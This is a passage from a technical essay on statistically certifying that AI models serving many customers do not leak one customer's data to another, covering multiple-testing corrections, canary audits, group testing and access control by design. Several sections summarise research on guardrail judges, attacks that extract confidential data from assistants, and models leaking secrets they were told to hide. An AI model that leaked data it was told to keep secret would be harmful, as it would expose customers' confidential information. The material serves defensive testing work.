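P(every pair passes) ≤ P(pair (i, j) passes) ≤ 0.05.

The bound is the same for six pairs as for 999,000, and it holds under any dependence between the tests. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test. The overall null hypothesis is that at least one pair leaks, which is the union of the individual null hypotheses. The tester rejects it only when every individual test rejects its own null hypothesis, which is the intersection.

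Berger also showed that under mild conditions the bound cannot be lower. The risk is greatest when the product narrowly fails one requirement and easily meets the others. If one pair leaks on exactly 1% of prompts and the rest never leak, a provider who runs 299 prompts per pair has a 4.95% chance of wrongly announcing that no pair leaks. If ten pairs leak at that rate, all ten must pass for the provider to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about one in ten trillion if the tests are independent.

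The warning that 95% confidence in each of six bounds does not give 95% confidence in all six applies to a provider who reports each result separately, not to one who makes a claim only when all six pairs pass. Suppose all six pairs among three customers leak at exactly 1%. At least one will pass its test about 26% of the time, and a provider who reports each result separately will then make a false statement. All six will almost never pass together, so a provider who waits for that will almost never make a false claim. Arceo and Narsing sent 300 probes among three tenants. To certify at 95% confidence that none of the six pairs leaks at 1% or more, they would have needed 1,794 clean probes, 299 for each pair.

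The correction is needed again when a single result is enough to support the claim. In a guest post, *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (2014), Berger contrasts the two designs and notes that this one, the union-intersection test, needs individual tests stricter than α. Researchers sometimes apply a correction they don't need. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether one language model derives from another by checking that its outputs match the suspected parent's more often than those of each model in an unrelated control group. They conclude that it does only if every comparison succeeds under Holm's limits. By Berger's argument, a plain 5% test for each comparison would give the same protection when there is one suspected parent. Nikolić and colleagues point out that running the test once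 for each of many suspects would need a further correction.

### Why a large fleet almost never passes

The intersection-union test protects customers well, but even a very good fleet will fail it if the provider tolerates no leaks. Suppose every pair has a harmless leakage rate of one in a million, 10,000 times below the threshold. Testing a fleet of 1,000 requires 299 million outputs, and about 299 of them will show a leak. The chance of seeing none is roughly 1 in 10^130. For an even chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about one in 430 million. A detector that wrongly reports a leak once in a million outputs would cause the same failure in a fleet with no leaks.

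The solution is to tolerate a few leaks per pair and run more prompts to compensate. The Clopper-Pearson bound gives the number of prompts that keeps each pair's chance of false assurance at 5%. The table shows the cost for a fleet of 1,000 and the chance that every pair passes, assuming that leaks occur independently:

| Leaks tolerated per pair | Prompts per pair | Outputs in total | Fleet passes if true rate is 1 in 1,000,000 | Fleet passes if true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
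|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299 million | almost never | almost never |
| 1 | 473 | 473 million | 89% | almost never |
| 2 | 628 | 627 million | over 99.9% | almost never |
| 3 | 773 | 772 million | over 99.9% | 25% |
| 4 | 913 | 912 million | over 99.9% | 95% |

Running about twice as many outputs therefore lets an excellent fleet pass a test it would otherwise have almost no chance of passing. If the harmless rate is one in 1,000, the provider has to tolerate about 13 leaks and run about 2,060 prompts per pair. The provider must choose the number of tolerated leaks before the run, based on a pilot or past releases.

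Pairs with leak rates just below the threshold are more likely to fail. With 913 prompts and four tolerated leaks, a pair that leaks on 0.5% of prompts fails about 48% of the time. One such pair can block the certificate for the whole fleet, even though the claim is true. Berger calls the chance of rejecting an acceptable product the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The intersection-union test caps the consumer's risk but doesn't limit the producer's.

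A certificate for one customer is much easier to obtain. Testing the hospital's 1,998 pairs with 299 prompts each takes about 597,000 outputs. If the true leak rate is one in a million, there is about a 55% chance that none of those outputs leaks. If the test allows one leak per pair, the hospital passes more than 99.9% of the time. But the 95% confidence applies to each customer separately, so if 100 customers each had one pair that leaked at exactly the threshold, about five would receive a false certificate.

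### Publishing a list of safe pairs

When some pairs fail, the provider may still want to publish a list of the ones that passed. The tests behind this list do need a correction for their number, because a single leaking pair makes the list wrong. If 10,000 pairs each leaked on exactly 1% of prompts, about 500 of them would pass the uncorrected 299-prompt test.

Bonferroni replaces the 5% tolerance with 0.05/999,000. Each pair then needs

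ln(0.05/999,000) / ln 0.99 = 1,672.6,

or 1,673 clean prompts, which makes about 1.7 billion outputs in total. With at least 95% confidence, no pair on the resulting list leaks at 1% or more. The correction multiplies the cost by only 5.6, even though the number of tests is almost a million, because the number of prompts grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The number of pairs itself grows with the square of the fleet. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 customers raises the prompts per pair from 1,673 to 2,131, an increase of 27%, but it multiplies the number of pairs by 100. The total comes to about 213 billion outputs, unless one output can serve for several pairs.

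Holm's method works particularly well here. If the true leak rate is one in a million, about 1,670 of the 999,000 pairs would show at least one leak in 1,673 prompts, and Bonferroni would certify none of them. Holm's method first tests the pairs with no leaks, which meet the Bonferroni limit. Only about 1,670 tests then remain, so the limit rises to 0.05/1,670, or about 0.00003. A pair with one leak has a p-value of about 0.0000009, well below that limit, so it is certified. The method will almost always certify the few pairs with two leaks as well, and the provider needs no additional outputs.

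Farzaneh and Simeone also describe fixed-sequence testing, which avoids dividing the tolerance. The tester chooses an order before seeing any results, tests each pair at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. All the pairs before that point go on the list. A leaking pair can get there only if the first leaking pair in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. With two tolerated leaks per pair, the tester of an excellent fleet would almost certainly reach the end of the sequence using 628 prompts per pair instead of 1,673. But if 100 leaking pairs were scattered at random through the order, the tester would usually stop after about 1% of the fleet, so the method helps only a provider who can guess which pairs are risky and put them last.

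Controlling the false discovery rate would require even fewer prompts. If at least 99.1% of pairs showed no leaks in 299 prompts each, Benjamini–Hochberg would certify all of those pairs. But the guarantee would allow up to 5% of the certified pairs to leak on average, or about 50,000 of nearly a million. Like a certificate based on a random sample, it would not assure an individual customer that their own pairs do not leak.

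If a provider is 95% confident that a corrected list contains no leaking pair, it can be equally confident that every leaking pair is among those left off the list, so engineers would know where to look next. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a guarantee of this form to trace where a model came from. Its method returns a set of candidates that includes all the model's true relatives with at least a preset confidence.

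### Corrections in recent work

Published uses of these methods involve far fewer tests. In one example, Farzaneh and Simeone use Learn-then-Test to choose among 12 versions of an image classifier. They allow an error rate of up to 20% and a 20% chance of certifying any version that exceeds it, so the Bonferroni correction allows each version a 1.7% chance of being wrongly certified. On 10,000 labelled images, the four best versions had error rates of about 16% and passed. Four others had measured error rates of 20.1–20.2% and failed, which is the right outcome when a version must be shown to be safe before it is certified.

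Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, apply the approach to language models that screen other models' inputs or outputs. A system prompt tells the screening model what to block. The goal is a prompt that misses at most a set share of attacks while letting through as many harmless messages as possible. Their simpler method, CPS, writes 20 candidate prompts and tests them all on separate data. It allows a 10% chance of any false certification, so under the Bonferroni correction each candidate is tested at the 0.5% level. Across two screening models, two datasets and three limits on missed attacks (10%, 20% and 30%), CPS certified no prompt in four of the 12 cases.

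Their second method, CRISP, writes new prompts in response to the results of earlier ones. This invalidates the Bonferroni argument, which assumes the tester fixed the list of candidates in advance. A provider who repairs leaks has the same problem. Suppose a pair leaks on 1% of prompts, and the provider keeps making repairs that don't work and retesting with 299 fresh prompts. After 14 rounds, the pair has about an even chance of having passed at least once.

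CRISP handles this by limiting how much information about the certification data reaches the search. It first computes an upper bound on missed attacks from the training data, and rejects the prompt if this bound is too high. Otherwise it computes a second bound from the certification data. If the training bound is higher, CRISP releases only that bound, so the search receives no information from the certification data except that the check succeeded. If not, CRISP releases a rounded estimate and counts a failure. The search ends when it reaches the allowed number of failures.

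CRISP also spreads its error tolerance over an unlimited number of checks, using weights proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The same weights would work for a provider who repairs one pair and retests it with fresh prompts. At a total tolerance of 5%, the first round needs 348 clean prompts, the second 486 and the third 567. The chance that the pair ever passes while leaking at 1% or more stays below 5%, no matter how many rounds there are. Methods based on e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid under continuous monitoring, address the related problem of testing while data keep arriving.

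CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 cases, and the share of missed attacks on fresh test data stayed within the limit every time. Jawad and colleagues repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of one dataset. At the 20% limit, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the limit on test data. At the 30% limit, it certified a prompt in all 50 splits, and all 50 prompts met the limit. The guarantee assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the certification data and doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the screening model.

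These limits are much looser than the 1% threshold in the leakage examples, but one of the tasks is directly relevant to leakage tests. In that task, the screening model read a confidential system prompt and an assistant's answer, then decided whether the answer revealed the prompt. At the 30% limit, the certified prompts missed 21% of leaks on test data with CPS and 8% with CRISP. A tester could use such a model as a detector and allow for its errors. If it misses at most 30% of leaks, the tester has to bound the observed rate at 0.7% to bound the true rate at 1%, which raises the number of clean prompts needed from 299 to 427. The 10% chance that the detector's certificate is wrong adds to the 5% for the pair, leaving 85% confidence. This calculation assumes that the detector does as well on leaks between customers as it did on the examples used to certify it.

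### A complete study of 210 pairs

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested every pair among 21 models with the same architecture, though for shared ancestry rather than leakage. Shared ancestry has no direction, so there were 210 pairs instead of 420. Both models descended from the same original in 69 of the pairs, but not in the other 141. The null hypothesis was that the two models had started training from independent random weights.

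One of their tests shuffles the internal units of one model 99 times, in ways that leave its behaviour unchanged, and checks whether the unshuffled weights are closer to the other model's than the shuffled ones are. All 69 related pairs got the lowest possible p-value, 1/100. That is too high for a Bonferroni correction over 210 pairs, which requires a p-value of about 0.00024 or less and so at least 4,199 shuffles per pair. For 999,000 pairs, it would take about 20 million shuffles per pair. Using a cut-off of 0.01 instead would produce an average of 1.4 false alarms among the 141 unrelated pairs.

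Two other tests avoid this problem. They match the internal units of the two models and calculate the p-value from a known formula, so it can be as small as the evidence warrants. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the computer's standard number format and would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for a fleet of any realistic size. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when the null hypothesis is true.

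The study shows that testing every pair can separate related from unrelated models without error when the evidence in each pair is overwhelming. A leak on 1% of prompts leaves much weaker evidence. The test also can't certify that two models are unrelated, because that is its null hypothesis, and a high p-value doesn't prove the null. All the configurations in a fleet descend from one base model, so a test for shared ancestry should flag every pair, whether or not any customer's data has leaked.

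## Covering every pair with fewer model runs

Testing every pair among 1,000 configurations takes 299 million outputs if each output tests only one pair. But one configuration's output could contain material from any of the other 999, so a tester who can recognise material from all of them can test 999 pairs with a single output. Several methods test many pairs with each output, though most were invented for other problems. Each reduces the number of outputs needed by assuming something about what leaks look like, how many there are or how they combine.

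### Scanning each output for every marker

Suppose the provider plants a different random string in each of 1,000 customer configurations, runs each configuration on 299 prompts, and searches every output for the other 999 strings. This takes 299,000 outputs, instead of the roughly 299 million needed to test each pair separately. The number of string searches is still about 299 million and grows with the square of the number of configurations, but searching a text for a string takes almost no compute compared with running a model.

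The results for different sources now come from the same outputs, so they aren't independent. The intersection-union test is still valid because its bound holds under any dependence. If no string appears in any output, the provider can say with 95% confidence that no pair leaks its string on 1% of prompts or more. A Bonferroni-corrected list of safe pairs needs 1,673 prompts per target, or 1.7 million outputs instead of 1.7 billion. For 10,000 customers, it needs 21 million outputs instead of 213 billion.

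The saving depends on the same prompts working for every source. If the hospital's data appears only when someone asks about the hospital, each target needs 299 prompts about the hospital, another 299 about the law firm and so on, which brings the total back to 299 million. Planted strings can go straight into a system prompt or a memory, but an adapter has to be trained on data that contains them.

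The detector's errors matter more as the number of comparisons grows. Checking one reply from each of 1,000 targets against 999 markers takes 999,000 comparisons. A detector that wrongly reports a match in 0.1% of them will raise about 999 false alarms in a fleet with no leaks. If ten pairs leaked, only about 1% of the alarms would be genuine. With 299 replies per target, the same detector would raise about 299,000 false alarms.

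Random strings avoid this problem. There are about 95 quadrillion strings of 12 lower-case letters, and a reply of 2,000 characters has fewer than 2,000 places where one could start. If nothing has leaked, the string is unrelated to the reply, so the chance of a match is at most about 2 in 100 trillion. Over 299 million comparisons, the chance of any false alarm is about 6 in a million.

### Leaks that contain no marker

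String matching finds only literal copies. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested how much information leaks without being copied. They gave a language model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second model then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one whose secret was a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

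The secret word did not appear in any story, so a string search would have found no leaks, but for five of the seven models tested, the reader matched the word to the story 64–79% of the time. One model whose secret word was "violin" described a slender stringed instrument and its bow. Given up to 20 guesses, Claude Opus 4.6 named the word from its own stories in 14 of 30 trials.

Stronger instructions did not remove the signal. When Holtzman and West told GPT-5.4 to avoid every theme associated with its secret word, the reader chose the correct story only 8.8% of the time. Someone who knew this could pick the story the reader rejected and be right 91% of the time. Short jokes had no measurable leak, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret word was. A provider that tests with short, formulaic answers could miss leaks that appear in longer writing.

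In this experiment, the secret was in the writer's own prompt. The equivalent in a fleet is a target whose context already contains another customer's data, for example through a shared memory. The study doesn't measure how often that happens, but it shows that finding no match in a string search would be poor evidence that the data had no effect.

A model that reads for meaning could replace the string search, but each comparison would then require a model run. The tester would need up to 299 million runs unless one run could cover many sources. A reader that is right 79% of the time would also get roughly 200,000 of 999,000 comparisons wrong. Repeating the comparisons with new stories would help only if the errors were random, and some are not. With GPT-5.4 as writer and reader, accuracy was 100% for "entropy" and 0% for "bracket".

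### Auditing a single training run

To detect leaks that enter through training, privacy researchers plant a different kind of marker. They add artificial records, called canaries, to the training data and check whether they can tell from the finished model which ones it was trained on. The older method adds or omits one canary at a time and retrains the model hundreds or thousands of times. In 2023, Steinke and colleagues showed how to test many canaries in one training run.

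In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure as a guessing game. The auditor prepares a set of canaries, includes a random half of them in the training data, trains the model once, and scores each canary by how well the model predicts it. A higher score makes it more likely that a canary was in the data, so the auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may abstain on the rest.

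The number of correct guesses gives a bound on ε, the differential privacy parameter. If training satisfies the simplest form of differential privacy, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Before seeing the model, the odds that a canary was included are even. After seeing it, they can be at most e^ε to 1, so each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Steinke and colleagues proved that, when a separate coin flip decides whether to include each canary, the canaries can share one training run without breaking this limit. For r guesses,

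P(at least v are right) ≤ P(Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v).

Suppose 90 of 100 guesses are right. The Clopper-Pearson calculation puts the probability of a correct guess at 83.6% or more, with 95% confidence, so ε is at least ln(0.836/0.164), or about 1.63. This would refute a developer's promise that ε is at most 1. With 100 guesses, even a perfect score would show only that ε is at least 3.5.

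If only 50 of the 100 guesses are right, the audit shows only that ε is at least zero, which is true of every model. The model may be private, or the auditor may have chosen poor canaries or scored them badly. An audit therefore gives a lower bound on leakage but can't certify its absence. An upper bound has to come from an analysis of the training procedure.

Recent improvements show that an audit's lower bound can be far below the actual leakage. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited an image classifier whose training procedure guaranteed an ε of at most 8. The method of Steinke and colleagues gave a lower bound on ε of about 3.3, a later method gave 4.7, and the new method gave 6.7. In terms of e^ε, the bound rose from a factor of about 27 with the oldest method to about 800 with the newest.

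Agrawal and colleagues got this improvement by keeping each canary's full score instead of reducing it to a guess. They fitted one bell curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the omitted ones, then calculated ε from the difference between the curves. The bound depends on bell curves describing the scores well. The auditor also has to see the noisy updates at every training step, which a customer or outside inspector usually can't.

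Better canaries help auditors who see only the finished model. Boglioni and colleagues adjusted the pixels of their canary images to make them easier to detect, which more than doubled the lower bound in some settings. Canaries in the same run can interfere with each other. If two are similar, including one improves the model's prediction of the other, and the auditor can no longer tell which was in the data. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, choose canaries that strongly affect their own scores but have little effect on each other's. They report better detection than earlier designs, with up to 100 times less computation to make the canaries.

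These experiments used image classifiers, but the game could be adapted to a fleet. The provider could prepare 20 canaries for each customer, flip a coin to decide whether each one enters that customer's training data, and train all the adapters once. To test for a leak from the law firm to the hospital, an auditor would use the hospital's model to guess which of the law firm's canaries were in the law firm's training data. Without a leak, all 20 guesses would be right about once in a million times, so luck would produce about one perfect score among the 999,000 pairs. The provider would need no extra training runs, but it would have to score 20,000 canaries on each of 1,000 models, or about 20 million scores. Ten correct guesses for a pair would be no evidence of a leak, but they would not certify that there was none.

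### Testing sources in pools

Some leaks change a target's behaviour without leaving anything that identifies the source. The tester can still find the source by testing several possible sources at once. For example, they could connect a group of customers to a shared memory, run the target, and compare its answers with the ones it gives when none of those customers is connected. If nothing changes, the tester can clear the whole group.

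This is group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 to find syphilis among army recruits. A laboratory mixes blood from several men and tests the mixture once. If the result is negative, none of them has syphilis. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the mathematics, including a simple lower limit on the number of tests needed.

Suppose at most five of the other 999 customers leak into a given target. There are about 8.25 trillion possible sets of leaking sources, and each set must produce a different pattern of test results. T yes-or-no tests have 2^T possible patterns, which is 4.4 trillion for 42 tests and 8.8 trillion for 43. The tester therefore needs at least 43 tests to be sure of identifying the sources, compared with 999 if each source is tested separately.

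An adaptive design, in which each pool depends on earlier results, comes close to this limit. The tester starts with all 999 sources in one pool and, if the result is positive, tests half of them. If that half is clean, a leaking source must be in the other half. Repeated halving finds one leaking source in at most ten further tests. The tester sets it aside and starts again with the rest. Finding all five and confirming that no others remain takes at most 56 tests. In Dorfman's original method, the tester divides the sources into about 71 pools of 14, then tests every member of each positive pool separately. This takes only two rounds but about 141 tests.

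When nothing leaks, the first test is enough, because the other tests are needed only to locate leaks. A provider that only wants to certify the fleet can therefore put all the sources in one pool and run 299 prompts per target, for a total of 299,000 outputs.

A fixed design chooses all the pools in advance. This suits a fleet because the provider can set up each pool of sources once and run all 1,000 targets against it, while an adaptive design would soon need different pools for different targets. *Explicit Non-Adaptive Combinatorial Group Testing Schemes* (Porat and Rothschild, 2007) gives a quick way to build fixed designs that identify any set of up to r leaking sources among n. The number of tests grows in proportion to r² ln n, compared with roughly in proportion to r for adaptive designs.

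A simpler method is to choose the pools at random. The tester puts each source in each pool with probability 1/6, then clears every source that appears in at least one clean pool. Aldridge and colleagues describe a standard argument showing that some design with 529 pools works for every possible set of five leaking sources. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of failing to clear a source that does not leak, 143 random pools are enough. If every test is correct, this method never clears a leaking source, even when more than five sources leak, though it would then leave more non-leaking sources uncleared.

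Real tests can miss leaks. Aldridge (2011), in *Interference Mitigation in Large Random Wireless Networks*, studies a similar problem, in which each receiver in a network has to find out which transmitters interfere with it. One error model in the thesis, the dilution channel, assumes that a test misses each interfering transmitter in a pool with probability u, so a pool containing k of them tests positive with probability 1 − u^k.

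A source that leaks on exactly 1% of prompts goes undetected in a 299-prompt test about 5% of the time, so u is 0.05. That source appears in about 24 of the 143 pools, and a single clean result is enough to clear it. If it is the only leaking source, the method will wrongly clear it about 70% of the time. Reducing this risk to 5% takes 614 prompts per pool, or about 88 million outputs for the fleet. That is less than a third of the outputs needed to test every pair separately, but a much smaller reduction than 43 tests instead of 999 would suggest. By Aldridge's estimate, a decoding method that allows for such misses needs only about 5% more tests in large problems, but the tester has to know how often misses occur.

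Dilution can also get worse as pools grow. Suppose a search tool passes only the ten most relevant passages to the model. A law firm's document might reach the hospital's assistant when only a few customers share the memory, but not when documents from 998 other customers can fill the same ten places. Finding no leak in the full pool would be weak evidence that smaller groups don't leak. The effects of different sources can also cancel out, for example if one customer's style makes answers longer and another's makes them shorter.

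Pooling stops being useful when leaks are common, because nearly every pool tests positive. With 50 leaking sources, the counting argument already gives a minimum of more than 280 tests per target. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that once 36.9% of the items are defective, or 369 of 999 sources, no adaptive method that must always be right can use fewer tests than testing each source separately. Fixed designs lose their advantage much earlier, since r² ln n, ignoring constants, reaches about 999 with only 12 leaking sources.

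### Predicting the pairs that nobody tested

A provider could also test some combinations and use a statistical model to predict the rest. Research on multitask learning, where one model trains on several tasks together, offers a way to do this. Some source tasks improve performance on a target task and others harm it, but trying every subset of k source tasks would take 2^k training runs.

Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, trained on random subsets instead. They gave each source task i a score θ_i and predicted the target's loss after training on a subset S as the sum of the scores of its members:

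g(S) = Σ θ_i, summed over the tasks i in S.

Linear regression finds the scores that best fit the observed losses. The number of subsets needed grows almost in proportion to the number of source tasks. On subsets not used in the fit, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance averaged 0.8.

This method would apply to customers whose data goes into shared adapters. If each run trains an adapter on the data of a random half of the 1,000 customers, the provider can measure that adapter's performance for each of those 500. About 2,000 runs would give each customer the 999 results needed to fit 999 scores, one for each other customer, though noise would increase the number of runs needed. Covering every pair by training on two customers at a time would take 499,500 runs.

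Later work found effects in language models that depend on direction, as leakage does. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) fine-tuned models 751 times, using eight types of training task generated from research texts. On one model, replacing an average source with definitions raised accuracy on multi-step questions by 5.3 percentage points, while adding multi-step questions to the training mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. They recorded their predictions for new mixtures before training on them, and the errors were less than half those of a baseline that ignored the mixture. In their three main settings, the set of sources present explained only 56–77% of the variation in a target's accuracy.

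Interactions between sources account for some of the rest. A linear model can't represent an effect that appears only when two customers' data are combined. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, use a more flexible regression that can. Compared with earlier methods, its estimates correlated 25% better with the results of removing each task and retraining. Zhang and colleagues also avoid most training runs by using gradients to estimate how a model would perform after training on each subset. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) uses a similar approximation to build a matrix of affinities between datasets.

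The fitted scores may not carry over to another way of combining customers' data. *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (2026) describes earlier experiments on image tasks that found no correlation between how much two tasks help each other when trained together and how well learning transfers from one to the other. Siboni and Rostami found that their scores agreed well across model sizes but much less on a second collection of texts. All these studies measured accuracy or loss, but a patient number could leak without affecting either, and one customer's data could reduce another's accuracy without revealing anything.

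Another approach gives each model a position on a map. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, took 1,018 language models and calculated the log-probability that each assigns to the same 10,000 texts. After subtracting the averages for each model and each text, they used the remaining 10,000 numbers as the model's coordinates, q. The distance between two models i and j then approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

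2 KL(i, j) ≈ ‖q_i − q_j‖² / 10,000.

This takes about 10 million text evaluations and gives distances for all 517,653 unordered pairs, without running any two models together. But the distance is the same in both directions, while the amount of leakage usually differs by direction. Two hospitals' assistants may also be close simply because they do similar work. And a leak that affects one rare prompt would barely change the target model's position on the map.

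A provider could get closer to a leakage test by making each of the 1,000 texts a record planted with one customer. The table of log-probabilities would then have a row for every target and a column for every source. Subtracting the base model's values would show which targets assign unusually high probability to which customers' records. This is essentially the scoring step of a privacy audit, so it has the same limitation. An unusually high value is evidence of a leak, but an ordinary one doesn't rule a leak out.

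Even a good prediction is weaker evidence than a test. If a pair passes 299 prompts, the bound on its leakage rate holds whatever the other pairs do. A predicted rate is reliable only if the pair follows the pattern found in other pairs, and an isolated leak breaks that pattern. On the map of Oyama and colleagues, 42 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among models. Such a summary keeps the broad differences and discards oddities that affect only one pair.

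Checking the predictions on a random sample of pairs gives no stronger guarantee than testing the same sample without them. The predictions would be more useful for choosing which pairs to sample more heavily, or which to put last in fixed-sequence testing.

The table compares the methods for a fleet of 1,000, using a 1% threshold and 95% confidence wherever a method can certify anything:

| Method | Work required | Main assumption | What the provider learns |
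|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test of every pair | 299 million outputs | The detector recognises every leak | No pair leaks, if all pass |
| Marker scan | 299,000 outputs and 299 million string comparisons | Leaks contain the planted string, and the same prompts work for all sources | No pair leaks its string, if all outputs are clean |
| One-run audit | One training run per adapter and about 20 million canary scores | A separate coin flip decides whether to include each canary | A lower bound on leakage, but no certificate of its absence |
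| One pool of all sources | 299,000 outputs | Pooling does not hide leaks | No source leaks into any target, if all pools are clean |
| 143 fixed pools | About 88 million outputs | At most five sources leak into each target, and pooling does not hide leaks | A list of suspects for each target, with at most a 5% chance of missing any given leaking source |
| Surrogate model | At least 2,000 training runs | The effects of different sources add up | A predicted effect for each ordered pair, with no bound on its error |
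| Model map | 10 million text evaluations | Leakage brings models closer together | A distance for each unordered pair, with no bound on leakage |

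## The case for separating configurations by construction

Testing can only estimate the probability of a leak, however many prompts a tester runs. Security engineers who favour separation by construction want to rule leaks out by design. In *Permissioned LLMs*, a paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) hold that access control is absolute: "you either achieve access control or not". They therefore reject probabilistic protections, including differential privacy.

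Microsoft researchers take the same position in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025). They demonstrated attacks that extracted confidential data from AI assistants. They describe existing defences, such as cleaning up prompts and filtering outputs, as "fundamentally probabilistic", and argue that only deterministic enforcement is reliable. Under their rule, everyone involved in an interaction must have permission to see all the content the model uses in training, retrieval or generation. Microsoft has built this rule into Copilot Tuning, which lets organisations fine-tune models on their own data.

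*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* explains why enforcement must happen outside the model. A language model receives its instructions and everyone else's text in one stream of tokens, so an attacker can write text that imitates an instruction. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by sending commands and data through separate channels. The paper proposes having an ordinary program, with no language model in it, check every action and data transfer against fixed rules. The guarantee covers only the actions and transfers that pass through that program.

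### How one argument covers every pair

Suppose the provider freezes the base model W and trains customer j's adapter, θ_j, only on that customer's data, D_j:

θ_j = Train(W, D_j).

A router, the software that matches each request to a configuration, then loads θ_j and no other adapter. The answer to a prompt x is

y = Generate(W, θ_j, x),

apart from random choices that do not depend on any customer. Another customer's data, D_i, appears in neither formula. If j is the hospital and i the law firm, deleting all the law firm's data would leave the probability of every possible answer from the hospital's assistant exactly the same. Computer scientists call this property non-interference.

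Separating configurations by construction gives a worst-case guarantee for every pair and every prompt, and it takes less work than testing. For a fleet of 1,000 configurations, the provider checks 1,000 training runs and one router rather than testing 999,000 ordered pairs. Each new customer adds one training run to check, instead of 2,000 pairs to test.

Even with non-interference, the leakage rate can be nonzero when the base model is the baseline. The proof shows only that the hospital's assistant would add liability disclaimers just as often if the law firm had never been a customer. It also assumes that D_j contains nothing derived from D_i. For example, if the hospital trains its assistant on text that the law firm's assistant wrote, the hospital's assistant might pick up the other's behaviour despite the separate weights.

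### What Permissioned LLMs proves

Jayaraman and colleagues call a set of records that require the same credentials a security domain. If customers share nothing, each customer's data is one domain. Let S_u be the set of domains that user u may access, and W_s the parameters that the provider changed by training on data from domain s. A response is relevant to S_u, whether or not it answers the question, if the model generates it using only the parameters W_s for domains in S_u and parameters that belong to no domain, such as those of the base model. The system enforces access control correctly if and only if every response to each user u is relevant to S_u.

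The literal definition is too weak on its own. Suppose the provider trained one adapter on both the hospital's and the law firm's data. A response from that adapter would count as relevant to the hospital because the hospital's data changed the adapter's parameters, even though the response might contain the law firm's secrets. The proof avoids this problem with a lemma stating that no data from outside S_u has changed the adapter that serves user u.

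The rest of the proof follows the data through the system. During training, the system sends each domain's records only to the adapters meant for them. When a query arrives, the system looks up the user's permissions and activates the matching adapter. The response therefore depends only on authorised data and the base model. Jayaraman and colleagues assume that the system always knows each user's permissions and that nobody can tamper with them, so the proof takes a correct router for granted.

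They extend the definition to retrieved documents by requiring the search tool to draw only on authorised domains. The ownership check that Arceo and Narsing tested is one such rule.

### Users with access to several domains

One adapter per customer is enough when each user belongs to a single customer. An auditor who works for both the hospital and the retailer needs knowledge from two domains. Jayaraman and colleagues compare three ways of providing it.

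The first mechanism, Activate, trains one adapter per domain. For a user with several permissions, it runs all the authorised adapters and averages their activations. The adapters interfere with each other, and performance collapsed beyond two domains. Merge also trains one adapter per domain, but then combines their weights into a new adapter for each set of permissions that some user holds. It works better for larger combinations, although quality still falls as they grow. Union trains a new adapter on the pooled data of each combination, which gives the best results but requires the most computation.

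With n domains there are 2^n − 1 non-empty combinations, which is 1,023 for ten domains and more than a million for twenty. Each domain's data goes into 2^(n−1) of them, so if one of ten domains withdrew its records, a provider with an adapter for every combination would have to retrain 512 adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer combinations than the maximum.

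The table compares the three mechanisms on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in ten subject areas. The last column shows how much more often the model reproduces an answer word for word when the right pair of domains is active than when a wrong pair is.

| Mechanism | Adapters to train for 10 domains | Gap with two domains, Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gap with two domains, Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
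| Activate | 10 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Merge | 10, plus up to 1,013 merged ones | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Union | Up to 1,023 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Separation reduces performance even for users with one domain, because each adapter learns from less data. On SimpleQA questions held out from training, Llama gave the exact answer 2% of the time with separate adapters and 17% with a single adapter trained on all ten domains. The difference was much smaller on most of the other datasets. *DOMBA* (2024) reports a similar drop in performance from training a separate model for each access level.

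### Two audit metrics that average over pairs

A proof about a design does not show that the engineers implemented it correctly, so Jayaraman and colleagues also propose two metrics for auditors. Both range from 0 to 1, and higher scores are supposed to indicate better access control.

The Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI) uses membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. For an ordered pair of domains (i, j), the auditor activates i's adapter and tries to tell i's training records from j's. The auditor can score the result with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random record from i looks more like training data than a random record from j. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The DDI is the mean score over all ordered pairs of non-overlapping domains or sets of domains.

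The Utility Gap Index (UGI) measures how much worse the model does on one domain's questions with another domain's adapter:

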